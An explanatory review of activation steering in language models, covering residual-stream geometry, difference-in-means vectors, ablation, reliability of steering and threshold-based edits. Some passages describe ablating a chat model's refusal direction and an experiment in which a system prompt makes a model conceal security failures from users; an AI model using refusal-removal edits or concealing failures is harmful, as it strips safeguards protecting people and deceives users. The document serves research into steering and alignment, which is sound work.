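# Steering language and multimodal models through their internal representations: added vectors compared with other interventions

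## What it means to steer a model's internal representations

Representation steering changes what a trained neural network does by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters set during training. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less can compute a vector, or list of numbers, associated with flattery and subtract it from the model's internal state each time the model produces a word. Researchers have steered language models, models that take in both images and text, and models that generate images or speech. The simplest edit adds a fixed vector. Others remove part of the internal state, rotate it, move it along a curve, or compute a different change for each input. Researchers compare these edits by how much of the wanted behaviour each produces and how much it disrupts everything else the model does.

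### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h here. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position on its own.

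Neither block overwrites the activation. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write the passage through layer l as two additions, with attention also drawing on the activations of earlier tokens:

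h_mid = h_l + Attention(Norm(h_l))

h_(l+1) = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

The residual stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. So when a researcher steers a model by adding a vector at layer 13, the vector reaches all later layers just as layer 13's own output does.

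The "Norm" in these equations matters more to steering than its modest place suggests. In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, three widely studied families of open models, it is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for an older normalisation step. RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its d entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, collected in the vector w:

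RMSNorm(h) = w ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

If h doubles, RMS(h) doubles too and the result is unchanged, so a block receives the direction of an activation but not its norm (its length). The division applies only to the copy that enters the block, and the stream itself keeps its length. If an edit doubles the length of h without changing its direction, the next block computes the same output as before, but adding that output to the longer stream changes the stream's direction only about half as much. Norms also grow steeply with depth, as Vu and Nguyen show for a Qwen model, so a vector that greatly changes the direction of an early activation may barely change that of a late one.

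### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations has a sensible effect. It holds that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. In the version described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature of the input has its own direction W, and an activation is a weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each x is the strength of one feature. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Such arithmetic is less reliable than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger test.

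The same survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, because days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers lie on a spiral in several other models. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since one example satisfies it. Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how one defines it. In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that labeled them "my piece" or "your piece" instead reached 99%.

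*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simplified model that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together favour linear structure. But Lee and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only for the last layer. Most steering happens in earlier layers. For the middle layers, the evidence for linear structure is empirical and specific to each concept and model.

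A linear direction can also mean more than one thing. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) discuss an experiment by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one vector and used it in two edits. They added it to activations, where its length affects the result, and they removed the part of each activation that lay along it, where only its direction matters. Both edits worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that the two results support different claims about the model, and that success with one operation is weak evidence about another.

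### How one vector carries many concepts

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, and a language model plainly needs more concepts than that. Many more directions fit if the angles only have to be close to right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of around 1/64, where zero would be an exact right angle. Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions, in nearly perpendicular directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature looks like faint activity in many others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once, which seems right for text, since a sentence about tax law rarely also concerns dogs, chess and the weather.

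Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make the argument exact in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They assume that at most k features are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, and that any two feature directions have a cosine smaller than ε/k. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction then gives that feature's true value plus at most k stray contributions, each below ε/k, so the total error stays below ε. They prove that storing m features this way takes on the order of k² log m dimensions, so for a fixed k, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the width of the stream.

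Side effects follow from the same arithmetic. In this idealised picture, adding α times a unit vector s changes the measured value of every other feature by α times the cosine between s and that feature's direction. When α is small, these changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. They grow in proportion to α, so a large enough α noticeably changes features that nobody meant to steer.

Garg and colleagues point out that the direction along which a model stores a feature isn't necessarily the best direction for detecting it. A good detector for "cat" has to be at right angles to the stored direction for "happy", even though the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" may overlap. A probe that recognises a behaviour perfectly can therefore be a poor vector for producing it.

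### The general form of an intervention

Every method in this field replaces an activation with some function of itself:

h ← g(h)

In practice, a short piece of code called a hook intercepts the activation h at a given layer and replaces it with g(h), and the model continues its computation from there. Writing the hook involves five decisions.

One is the direction s, a unit vector that researchers usually obtain by contrasting activations on examples that do and do not show a behaviour. Another is the operation, meaning the form of g. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) listed three operations: adding or subtracting a vector; adding it with a sign that depends on the activation, so that each activation moves further in the direction it already leans; and removing the activation's component along the vector.

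Strength is the number that sets how large the edit is, and its meaning depends on the method. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) notes that it can be a coefficient on an added vector, a target cosine between the activation and the concept direction, or an angle of rotation. Strength values therefore can't be compared directly between papers that use different methods.

A steering method must also specify which layers and token positions to edit. Added vectors tend to work best in the middle of the network. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found that the effect peaked around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. Some methods edit only the start of the prompt, others edit every token after the prompt, and others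 edit all tokens. For instance, in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) use a single hook three-quarters of the way up the model and replace the activation at every position during generation.

### A short history

By 2016, image researchers had found that moving a generator's internal state in a certain direction made the faces in its images smile. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from language models, but each vector required its own run of gradient descent.

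Methods that needed less computation arrived in 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, published that June, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested a LLaMA model on a benchmark of common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations separated true answers from false ones with an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. To narrow this gap, they picked out the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) whose outputs best predicted truth, and shifted those outputs in the direction associated with true answers at each step of generation. The share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

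Activation addition followed in August. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model separately on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model continued a new prompt. With the vector added, the model continued "I hate you because…" by saying how beautiful the other person was. The method needed only two words of data and no training. In October, Zou and colleagues named the wider programme representation engineering and divided it into reading concepts from activations and controlling them. They warned that success at reading does not ensure success at control. In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which became the standard baseline. It reduces noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs of prompts instead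 of using a single pair, and it adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

Later methods changed the geometry of the edit. Vu and Nguyen's 2025 method rotates activations within a plane, and Spherical Steering (2026) rotates them towards a target direction while keeping their norm constant. Other recent methods, including Curveball Steering, move activations along a curved path instead of a straight line.

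### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt changes the model's input and fine-tuning changes its weights through further training, while steering leaves both unchanged. Its strength can be adjusted continuously, unlike a prompt's wording, and it takes up no room in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once. Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes, and less computation. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. However, Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill. Steering also requires access to the activations, which customers who reach a model only through a company's interface do not have.

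Steering vectors can also be combined with prompting. On questions about whether the model would accept changes to itself, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the accepting answer an average probability of 0.57. Panickssery and colleagues raised that to 0.79 with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), to 0.83 with a vector, and to 0.93 with both. Adding a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, changed the sycophancy score only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

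Steering overlaps with fine-tuning. A constant vector added at every position of a layer acts as a bias term, which is one of a network's ordinary parameters. Zou and colleagues also train small weight modules to reproduce the effect of steering.

### Efficacy and side effects

Comparisons of interventions weigh efficacy against side effects. Efficacy is how well an intervention produces the intended behaviour. Researchers measure it by checking the probability a model gives to certain multiple-choice answers, running a classifier over the generated text, or having another model grade the responses. A side effect is any change in quality, ability or behaviour other than the intended one.

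The line between them depends on the goal. A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never states a falsehood, so Li and colleagues multiply their truthfulness score by an informativeness score. They still found that steering more strongly toward truthfulness made the answers less helpful.

The most common measure of side effects is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token, so a perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Papers use it in two easily confused ways. Aparin and Gaintseva test whether the steered model still works by having it predict ordinary Wikipedia passages. Turner and colleagues have a separate model score the text that the steered model writes, to test whether that text is fluent. Many papers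 add a test of knowledge such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

A later version of Turner and colleagues' paper shows why one number is not enough to evaluate steering. On one set of prompts, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector cut a toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while the output's perplexity rose from 16.0 to 20.4. On prompts from an abusive internet forum, toxicity fell only from 0.323 to 0.305, and perplexity rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

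The strength of an intervention affects both its efficacy and its side effects. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note that the intended behaviour does not appear if the push is too small, and that the model's performance collapses if it is too large. Any method can look effective at high strength or harmless at low strength, so a fair comparison has to vary the strength of each method and compare their side effects at equal efficacy.

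## Adding a fixed vector

Additive steering replaces an activation h with h + αs, where s is the direction and α the strength. The term αs is the same for every token and every input. Designing an additive method therefore means finding s and choosing α, the layer and the tokens to steer.

### From contrasting examples to a vector

Researchers usually build a steering vector from pairs of examples that differ only in the behaviour of interest. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours from multiple-choice questions. For one behaviour, preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, a typical question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The positive example is the question followed by "(B", and the negative example is the same question followed by "(A". *Analysing the Generalisation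 and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same format and assigns the letters to the answers at random, because otherwise the vector might capture only the difference between the letters A and B.

Braun ran Llama 2 7B Chat on both examples and recorded the activation at layer 13, at the position of the answer letter. Because the question is the same in both, subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the question contributes. The remainder still varies between questions, so Braun averaged it over N pairs:

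v = (1/N) Σ [h(positive example) − h(negative example)]

This vector is the difference in means, because averaging the pairwise differences gives the same result as subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one. For most of the 36 behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

Some researchers add v without normalizing it, so a strength of 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Others first divide v by its length to get the unit vector s. The strength alone then determines the size of the edit, as Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*.

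The position at which activations are recorded matters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading activations at a fixed index often captured padding (filler that makes texts equally long) or the end-of-text token. The parenthesis after the answer letter had to be located separately for each model.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only the text and position that supplied the activations, in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviours included mentioning cats, using many emoji and refusing requests. A steered answer succeeded if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour gave an average success rate of 0.476. Activations averaged over an answer that showed the behaviour, with no prompt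 before it, gave 0.198. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector comes from the moment just before the model produces the behaviour, not from text that already shows it.

The ranking was different in the Qwen model, where averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last prompt token (0.527 against 0.506). In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also got better steering from activations averaged over the model's responses than from the last prompt token. Those responses came after a prompt that asked for the behaviour or its opposite, so their method is closer to Ye and colleagues' prompt-and-answer condition than to the weak answer-only one.

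### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one was much the same for many behaviours, so they used layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer depended strongly on the concept. These findings may differ because Tan and colleagues measured the model's preference between two answer tokens, while Robertson and colleagues had a language model grade freely written responses. An experiment by Turner and colleagues also suggests that no single depth suits every vector. The effect of their vector for weddings peaked at layer 6 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL, where it made the model discuss weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering.

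Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, warn that steering at the wrong layer can give worse results than not steering. *Where to Steer* (2026) proves that the right layer can depend on the input. In its toy example, which has two layers and four possible inputs, steering works properly only at layer 1 for two of the inputs and only at layer 2 for the other two. Steering any of the inputs at the wrong layer moves the output away from the target.

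Trying every layer at every strength takes a lot of computation, because each trial requires generating and grading many responses. To narrow the search, Robertson and colleagues computed the average cosine between the example differences at the last prompt token of each layer. Layers where the differences pointed in similar directions were more likely to steer well. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest average cosine cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by 39.8% on average. Nguyen and colleagues instead score each layer by the spread of its example differences, measured as the total length of the shortest tree that connects them.

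Another option is to steer at every layer, each with its own vector. Deshpande and colleagues point out that this removes the need to search for the best layer. Researchers also differ on which tokens to steer. Tan and colleagues add the vector only at the last position, just before the answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds it at layer 40 at every position during generation. The model always picks its most probable token, so that any change in the text comes from α and not from chance. The paper also includes a run with α = 0 to catch differences caused by the software.

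### Why one strength is a different dose for different tokens

A two-dimensional example shows how adding a vector changes an activation. Let s = (1, 0), and let an activation's concept score be its cosine with s. The activation h = (3, 4) has a norm of 5 and a concept score of 3/5 = 0.60. Adding 3s gives (6, 4), which raises the norm to 7.21 and the concept score to 0.83.

A token with the activation (6, 8) also has a concept score of 0.60, because it points in the same direction as (3, 4), but it is twice as long. Adding 3s gives (9, 8), which raises the score only to 0.75. Reaching 0.83 would require adding 6s.

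In general, if c is the concept score before the edit and r = α/‖h‖ is the strength relative to the activation's norm, the score afterwards is:

(c + r) / √(1 + 2cr + r²)

The result depends on α only through r. A block receives only the direction of an activation, so r is a better guide than α to how much the edit changes the block's input. The same α makes a larger edit relative to a short activation than to a long one.

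The effect of adding a vector also depends on the activation's starting direction. Adding 3s to (−3, 4) gives (0, 4), which raises the concept score from −0.60 to 0 and shortens the activation from 5 to 4. Because addition changes direction and length together, separating their effects takes experiments designed for that purpose. This geometry alone doesn't determine how behaviour changes as α increases, because that also depends on what the later layers do with the edited activation.

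### Other ways to find the direction

The difference in means uses only the centres of the two groups of activations. Several other methods use more information from the examples to find a direction, then add it in the same way.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and researchers usually apply it to the example differences. Ye and colleagues first subtract the average difference from each one. The first component is then the direction in which the differences vary most around their average, which may be only weakly related to the average itself. A principal component also has no natural sign, because s and −s describe the same axis. The method in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fixes the signs, takes a weighted sum of several components and rescales the result to the length of the difference in means.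 Without the rescaling, a comparison of the two vectors would partly reflect their different strengths.

The weight vector of a linear probe trained to tell the two groups apart can also serve as s. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups. Linear discriminant analysis gives a similar direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two group averages and Σ describes how activations vary within the groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. This helps a classifier, but Garg and colleagues' argument about detection implies that it need not help steering. One method in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, therefore replaces the probe's weights with a direction from regression. Regressing each entry of the activation on a yes-or-no label gives slopes equal to the difference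 in means.

Recursive feature machines extend probing to classifiers with curved boundaries. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes training such a classifier on the activations and computing a matrix from its gradients, which measure how its prediction changes with each activation. The top eigenvector of that matrix is the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive.

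A trained sparse autoencoder provides a set of candidate steering directions. This separate network encodes each activation as a long list of mostly zero feature values, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), and approximately reconstructs the activation as W_dec z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and researchers must choose among thousands of features. One method, from *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), scores each feature by the gap between its average values on two contrasting datasets, divided by the sum of its variances. It multiplies the high-scoring features by a constant, converts the result back into activations and uses the normalised difference between the dataset averages as the steering vector.

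However, the dictionary may not contain the right feature. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites findings that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. In another case, autoencoders for a chat model contained no refusal direction because they were trained on the general text used to pretrain the base model.

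Finally, gradient descent can train a vector to make the wanted output more probable. The early vectors of Subramani and colleagues could each make a model reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly, but worked only for that sentence. More recently, researchers have trained vectors on many examples, or even a single one, in the hope that they generalise. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that trained vectors can give strong control, but object that they are harder to interpret, take more compute to train and have more settings to tune. Some trained methods compute a different edit for each input.

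These methods can produce different directions that have similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a difference in means with a principal component for several traits and two models. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed well away from each other, yet their average effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The effects could also be this similar if neither vector did much. Still, treating any one of these vectors as the model's own direction for a concept is risky. Tan and colleagues saw no evidence in the literature that other ways of combining the examples beat the difference in means.

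### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Tan and colleagues measured its effect on each input separately, using 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They used the logit difference, which is the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour minus its score for the other answer, before the model converts scores into probabilities. For each input, they recorded this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line. They call an input anti-steerable if its line slopes downwards, which means the vector makes the behaviour less likely. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

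Some of this variation had a superficial cause. On some datasets, a vector worked much better when the behaviour corresponded to "A" rather than "B", or to "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the examples. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Steering also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which suggests that success depends more on the behaviour or its examples than on the particular model.

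Tan and colleagues then changed the system prompt or user prompt after building the vector. Steering usually still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people often want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

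*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for the cause of the unreliability in the examples used to build the vectors. Braun used 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model, built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it at a strength of 1 on 500 other questions. He tried seven ways of writing the examples, some with explicit instructions to show the behaviour, some with five demonstrations and some with the answer already filled in. All seven raised the average logit difference, but between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the format. For individual datasets, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50%.

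Better-written examples did not solve the problem. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet largely the same datasets were easy to steer with each format. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported the same pattern.

Two properties of the training activations did predict success. One was how closely the example differences agreed in direction, measured by their average cosine with the steering vector. When agreement was high, the vector had a larger effect and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. Differences that agreed less partly cancelled when averaged, which left a shorter vector. In the datasets that steered worst, the typical difference was more than four times as long as the steering vector, compared with about twice as long in the datasets that steered best.

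The other predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separated along the steering direction. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their averages and computed the distance between the averages relative to the spread within each group:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2)

The groups formed two distinct clusters on this line for behaviours that steered well, but overlapped for those that steered badly. Linear discriminant analysis could still find a direction that separated the overlapping groups, so a linear classifier could distinguish them, but the steering vector was not aligned with that direction.

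Braun's explanation is that no single direction represents these behaviours well, and he treats the letter bias that Tan and colleagues reported as one example. His evidence is a correlation in one model on multiple-choice questions. Robertson and colleagues instead think that a useful vector often exists but that studies with a fixed layer and strength miss it. But their results also partly support Braun's explanation. Concepts whose direction changed more from one question to another took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower scores even after tuning (−0.46). Tuning also aims to improve the average, so it can leave many individual inputs moving the wrong way.

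A vector may also fail to steer a model even when the activations for two concepts are separate. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and found that steering worked best when the model's own output layer could decode the concept from the activation being steered. Some concepts were present in the activations, but the output layer could not decode them, and adding their vectors had no effect.

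Increasing the steering strength also does not solve the problem of inputs that resist steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A multiplier of 8 moved the logit difference on nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes detecting failures early. Its method generates a few steered tokens, runs the unsteered model over the same tokens, and uses a classifier to predict from the two sets of activations whether steering will succeed. The classifier's most common mistake was to predict that the steering would be too weak, which happened in 20% to 37% of the cases where steering succeeded.

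### Whether an added vector recreates a natural state

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a steering vector puts the model into the state it would have reached if the prompt had called for the behaviour. They used function vectors, which capture a task that a prompt demonstrates by example, such as translating English words into Spanish. To build one, they found the attention heads that contributed most to the task and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 prompts, each with ten correct examples followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for "cat", and tested whether the vector could restore the right answer when the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.

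As a reference, Shih and colleagues copied the last token's natural activations from the correct version of each prompt into the shuffled version, at the steering layer and all later layers. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows the effect of each of the other edits, applied at a single layer, as a share of the reference effect. The effect is the increase in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

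| Edit at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change lengthened to match the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
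| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the natural activation into that layer did almost nothing, so the function vector probably does not work by recreating that activation. The vector also stopped working when shortened to the size of the natural change in activation between the shuffled and correct prompts. At its usual strength, it was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

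When the edits had equal length, only the right task's vector helped Llama, so size alone does not explain the effect in that model. In Qwen, another task's vector worked even better than the intended one, and a random direction had about a third as much effect. A large effect in Qwen is therefore poor evidence that the vector contains anything specific to the task.

In further tests on more tasks, Shih and colleagues examined what happened to the vector inside the model. They added it at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived, but it disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. They also assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without the vector, the models usually followed the new assignment, but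 the vector's effect did not switch with it.

The main comparison covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and it edits only the last token. The natural state may be spread over several tokens or layers, and copying one activation would then fail even though the state exists. The results rule out the simple explanation that the vector supplies the missing activation at that layer and token.

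Adding a vector can set a state that the model then uses. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state without changing the text. The edit added the difference between the average activations for two states, within a 16-dimensional subspace. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random subspaces. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. A function vector for the first version also produced the intended next state 64% of the time. But its median cosine similarity with the successful state edit was 0.25, and no more than 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace where the model kept the state.

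## Removing, setting and rescaling a component

Additive steering makes the same change to every activation, whatever it already contains. Other edits compute the change from the activation itself. Most of them start from the activation's component along the unit concept direction s. This component is the dot product s·h, which measures how far the activation h extends along s.

### Removing a component

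Directional ablation subtracts the whole component:

h ← h − s(s·h)

With s = (1, 0), ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) and (6, 8) into (0, 8). The result is always at right angles to s, so its concept score is zero however large the original component was. Ablation has no strength α for researchers to tune.

Plain ablation has no intermediate setting. Vu and Nguyen object that this rules out partial suppression, and that ablation ignores negative components. In a Qwen model, they found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts had components of opposite sign along the refusal direction. If the first coordinate is the component being removed, ablation moves both (3, 4) and (−3, 4) to (0, 4). It can neutralise a behaviour but not produce its opposite, and it pushes an activation that already pointed away from the behaviour back towards it.

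*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) writes the edit as h − β(s·h)s, where the coefficient β sets how much of the component is removed. Values between 0 and 1 remove part of it, 1 is ablation, and 2 reverses the component's sign, which reflects the activation. Reflection works in both directions, so when Gaintseva and colleagues used it to replace horses with motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, it also replaced motorcycles with horses. On prompts that asked for a motorcycle, the images' similarity to "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9.

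The paper's own method, MidSteer, avoids this by fitting an affine edit, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The fitted edit is the smallest one that gives activations the same covariance with the label "horse" as they previously had with "motorcycle". MidSteer converted horses about as well as reflection did and left the motorcycle score at 70.7.

Gaintseva and colleagues also work out when ablation is the smallest edit that removes a concept. A linear predictor trained with squared error cannot recover a concept if the activations have zero covariance with the concept's label. Among the affine edits that make this covariance zero, ablation changes the activations least if their average is zero and they vary equally and without correlation in all directions. Real activations rarely meet these conditions. LEACE, an earlier method by Belrose and colleagues,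 gives the smallest edit in the general case. If only the average differs from zero, LEACE sets the component to its average value instead of to zero.

### Setting a component to a target

The edit that sets a component to a chosen target t is:

h ← h + (t − s·h)s

Ablation is the case t = 0. Setting the component to t = 6 turns (3, 4) into (6, 4) and leaves (6, 8) unchanged, because the component of (6, 8) is already 6. Adding 3s would change both activations. The table shows the result of each edit on three activations.

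| Edit, with s = (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3s | (6, 4) | (9, 8) | (0, 4) |
| Remove half the component (β = 0.5) | (1.5, 4) | (3, 8) | (−1.5, 4) |
| Ablate (β = 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 8) | (0, 4) |
| Reflect (β = 2) | (−3, 4) | (−6, 8) | (3, 4) |
| Set to t = 6 | (6, 4) | (6, 8) | (6, 4) |

The target can take any value, so this edit allows intermediate settings. Activations with the same component can still point in different directions. For example, (6, 4) has a concept score of 0.83, while (6, 8) has a score of 0.60. As with addition, long activations need a larger target to reach the same score. Using a single target also lowers any component that was above it.

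### Steering only the tokens below a threshold

To avoid pulling down components that are already high, an edit can skip them. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared two such edits with ordinary addition. For honesty, they trained a linear classifier on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, averaged over each of its honest and dishonest responses to 50 scenarios. The classifier's weights gave the direction s, and its boundary gave a threshold m for the component. They then tested three edits:

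- Fixed-coefficient steering (SwFC) adds α times the gap between the two groups' average components, along s, to every token.
- Target-projection steering (StTP) leaves a token alone if its component is at least m. Otherwise it sets the component to μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the component over the honest responses.
- Mirror-projection steering (StMP) also acts only below m, but adds 2α(m − s·h)s. The further a token falls below the threshold, the more it moves.

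In the honesty test, a system prompt told the model to conceal a failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, from the user it affected. In a second test, the prompt made the model dismissive towards distressed users. Steering had to restore honesty or compassion with the harmful prompt still in place. A language model graded responses to 112 honesty scenarios and 40 compassion prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. For each method, Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that scored highest while keeping coherence close to that of the well-behaved model. Without steering, the model scored 82.2 on MMLU.

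| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | – | 81 | – |
| Harmful prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| SwFC | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour. StTP caused less knowledge loss than SwFC under compassion steering but more under honesty steering, where both produced nearly the same level of honesty. Herbster and colleagues attribute the greater loss to neutral tokens, such as those in exam questions, which are neither honest nor dishonest. On Llama, the components of these tokens fall below or around the threshold that separates honest from dishonest answers, so StTP steers many tokens that need no correction.

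It also moves them a long way, because the chosen α of 36 puts the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. These standard deviations come from activations averaged over whole responses, which vary less than those of single tokens. StMP barely moves tokens just below the threshold, which fits its smaller loss, but it also restored less honesty.

Honesty steering with StTP lowered Qwen3.6-27B's MMLU score by no more than about 0.6 points. This supports the explanation that the loss depends on where a particular model's neutral tokens lie. But StTP was less effective than SwFC in this model, reaching an honesty score of 66 compared with 80.

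StTP makes abrupt edits even when α is lowered to 0. It still moves a token just below the threshold to the honest average but leaves one just above it unchanged. StMP, by contrast, has useful intermediate settings because its edit shrinks to zero as α approaches zero or as the component approaches the threshold.

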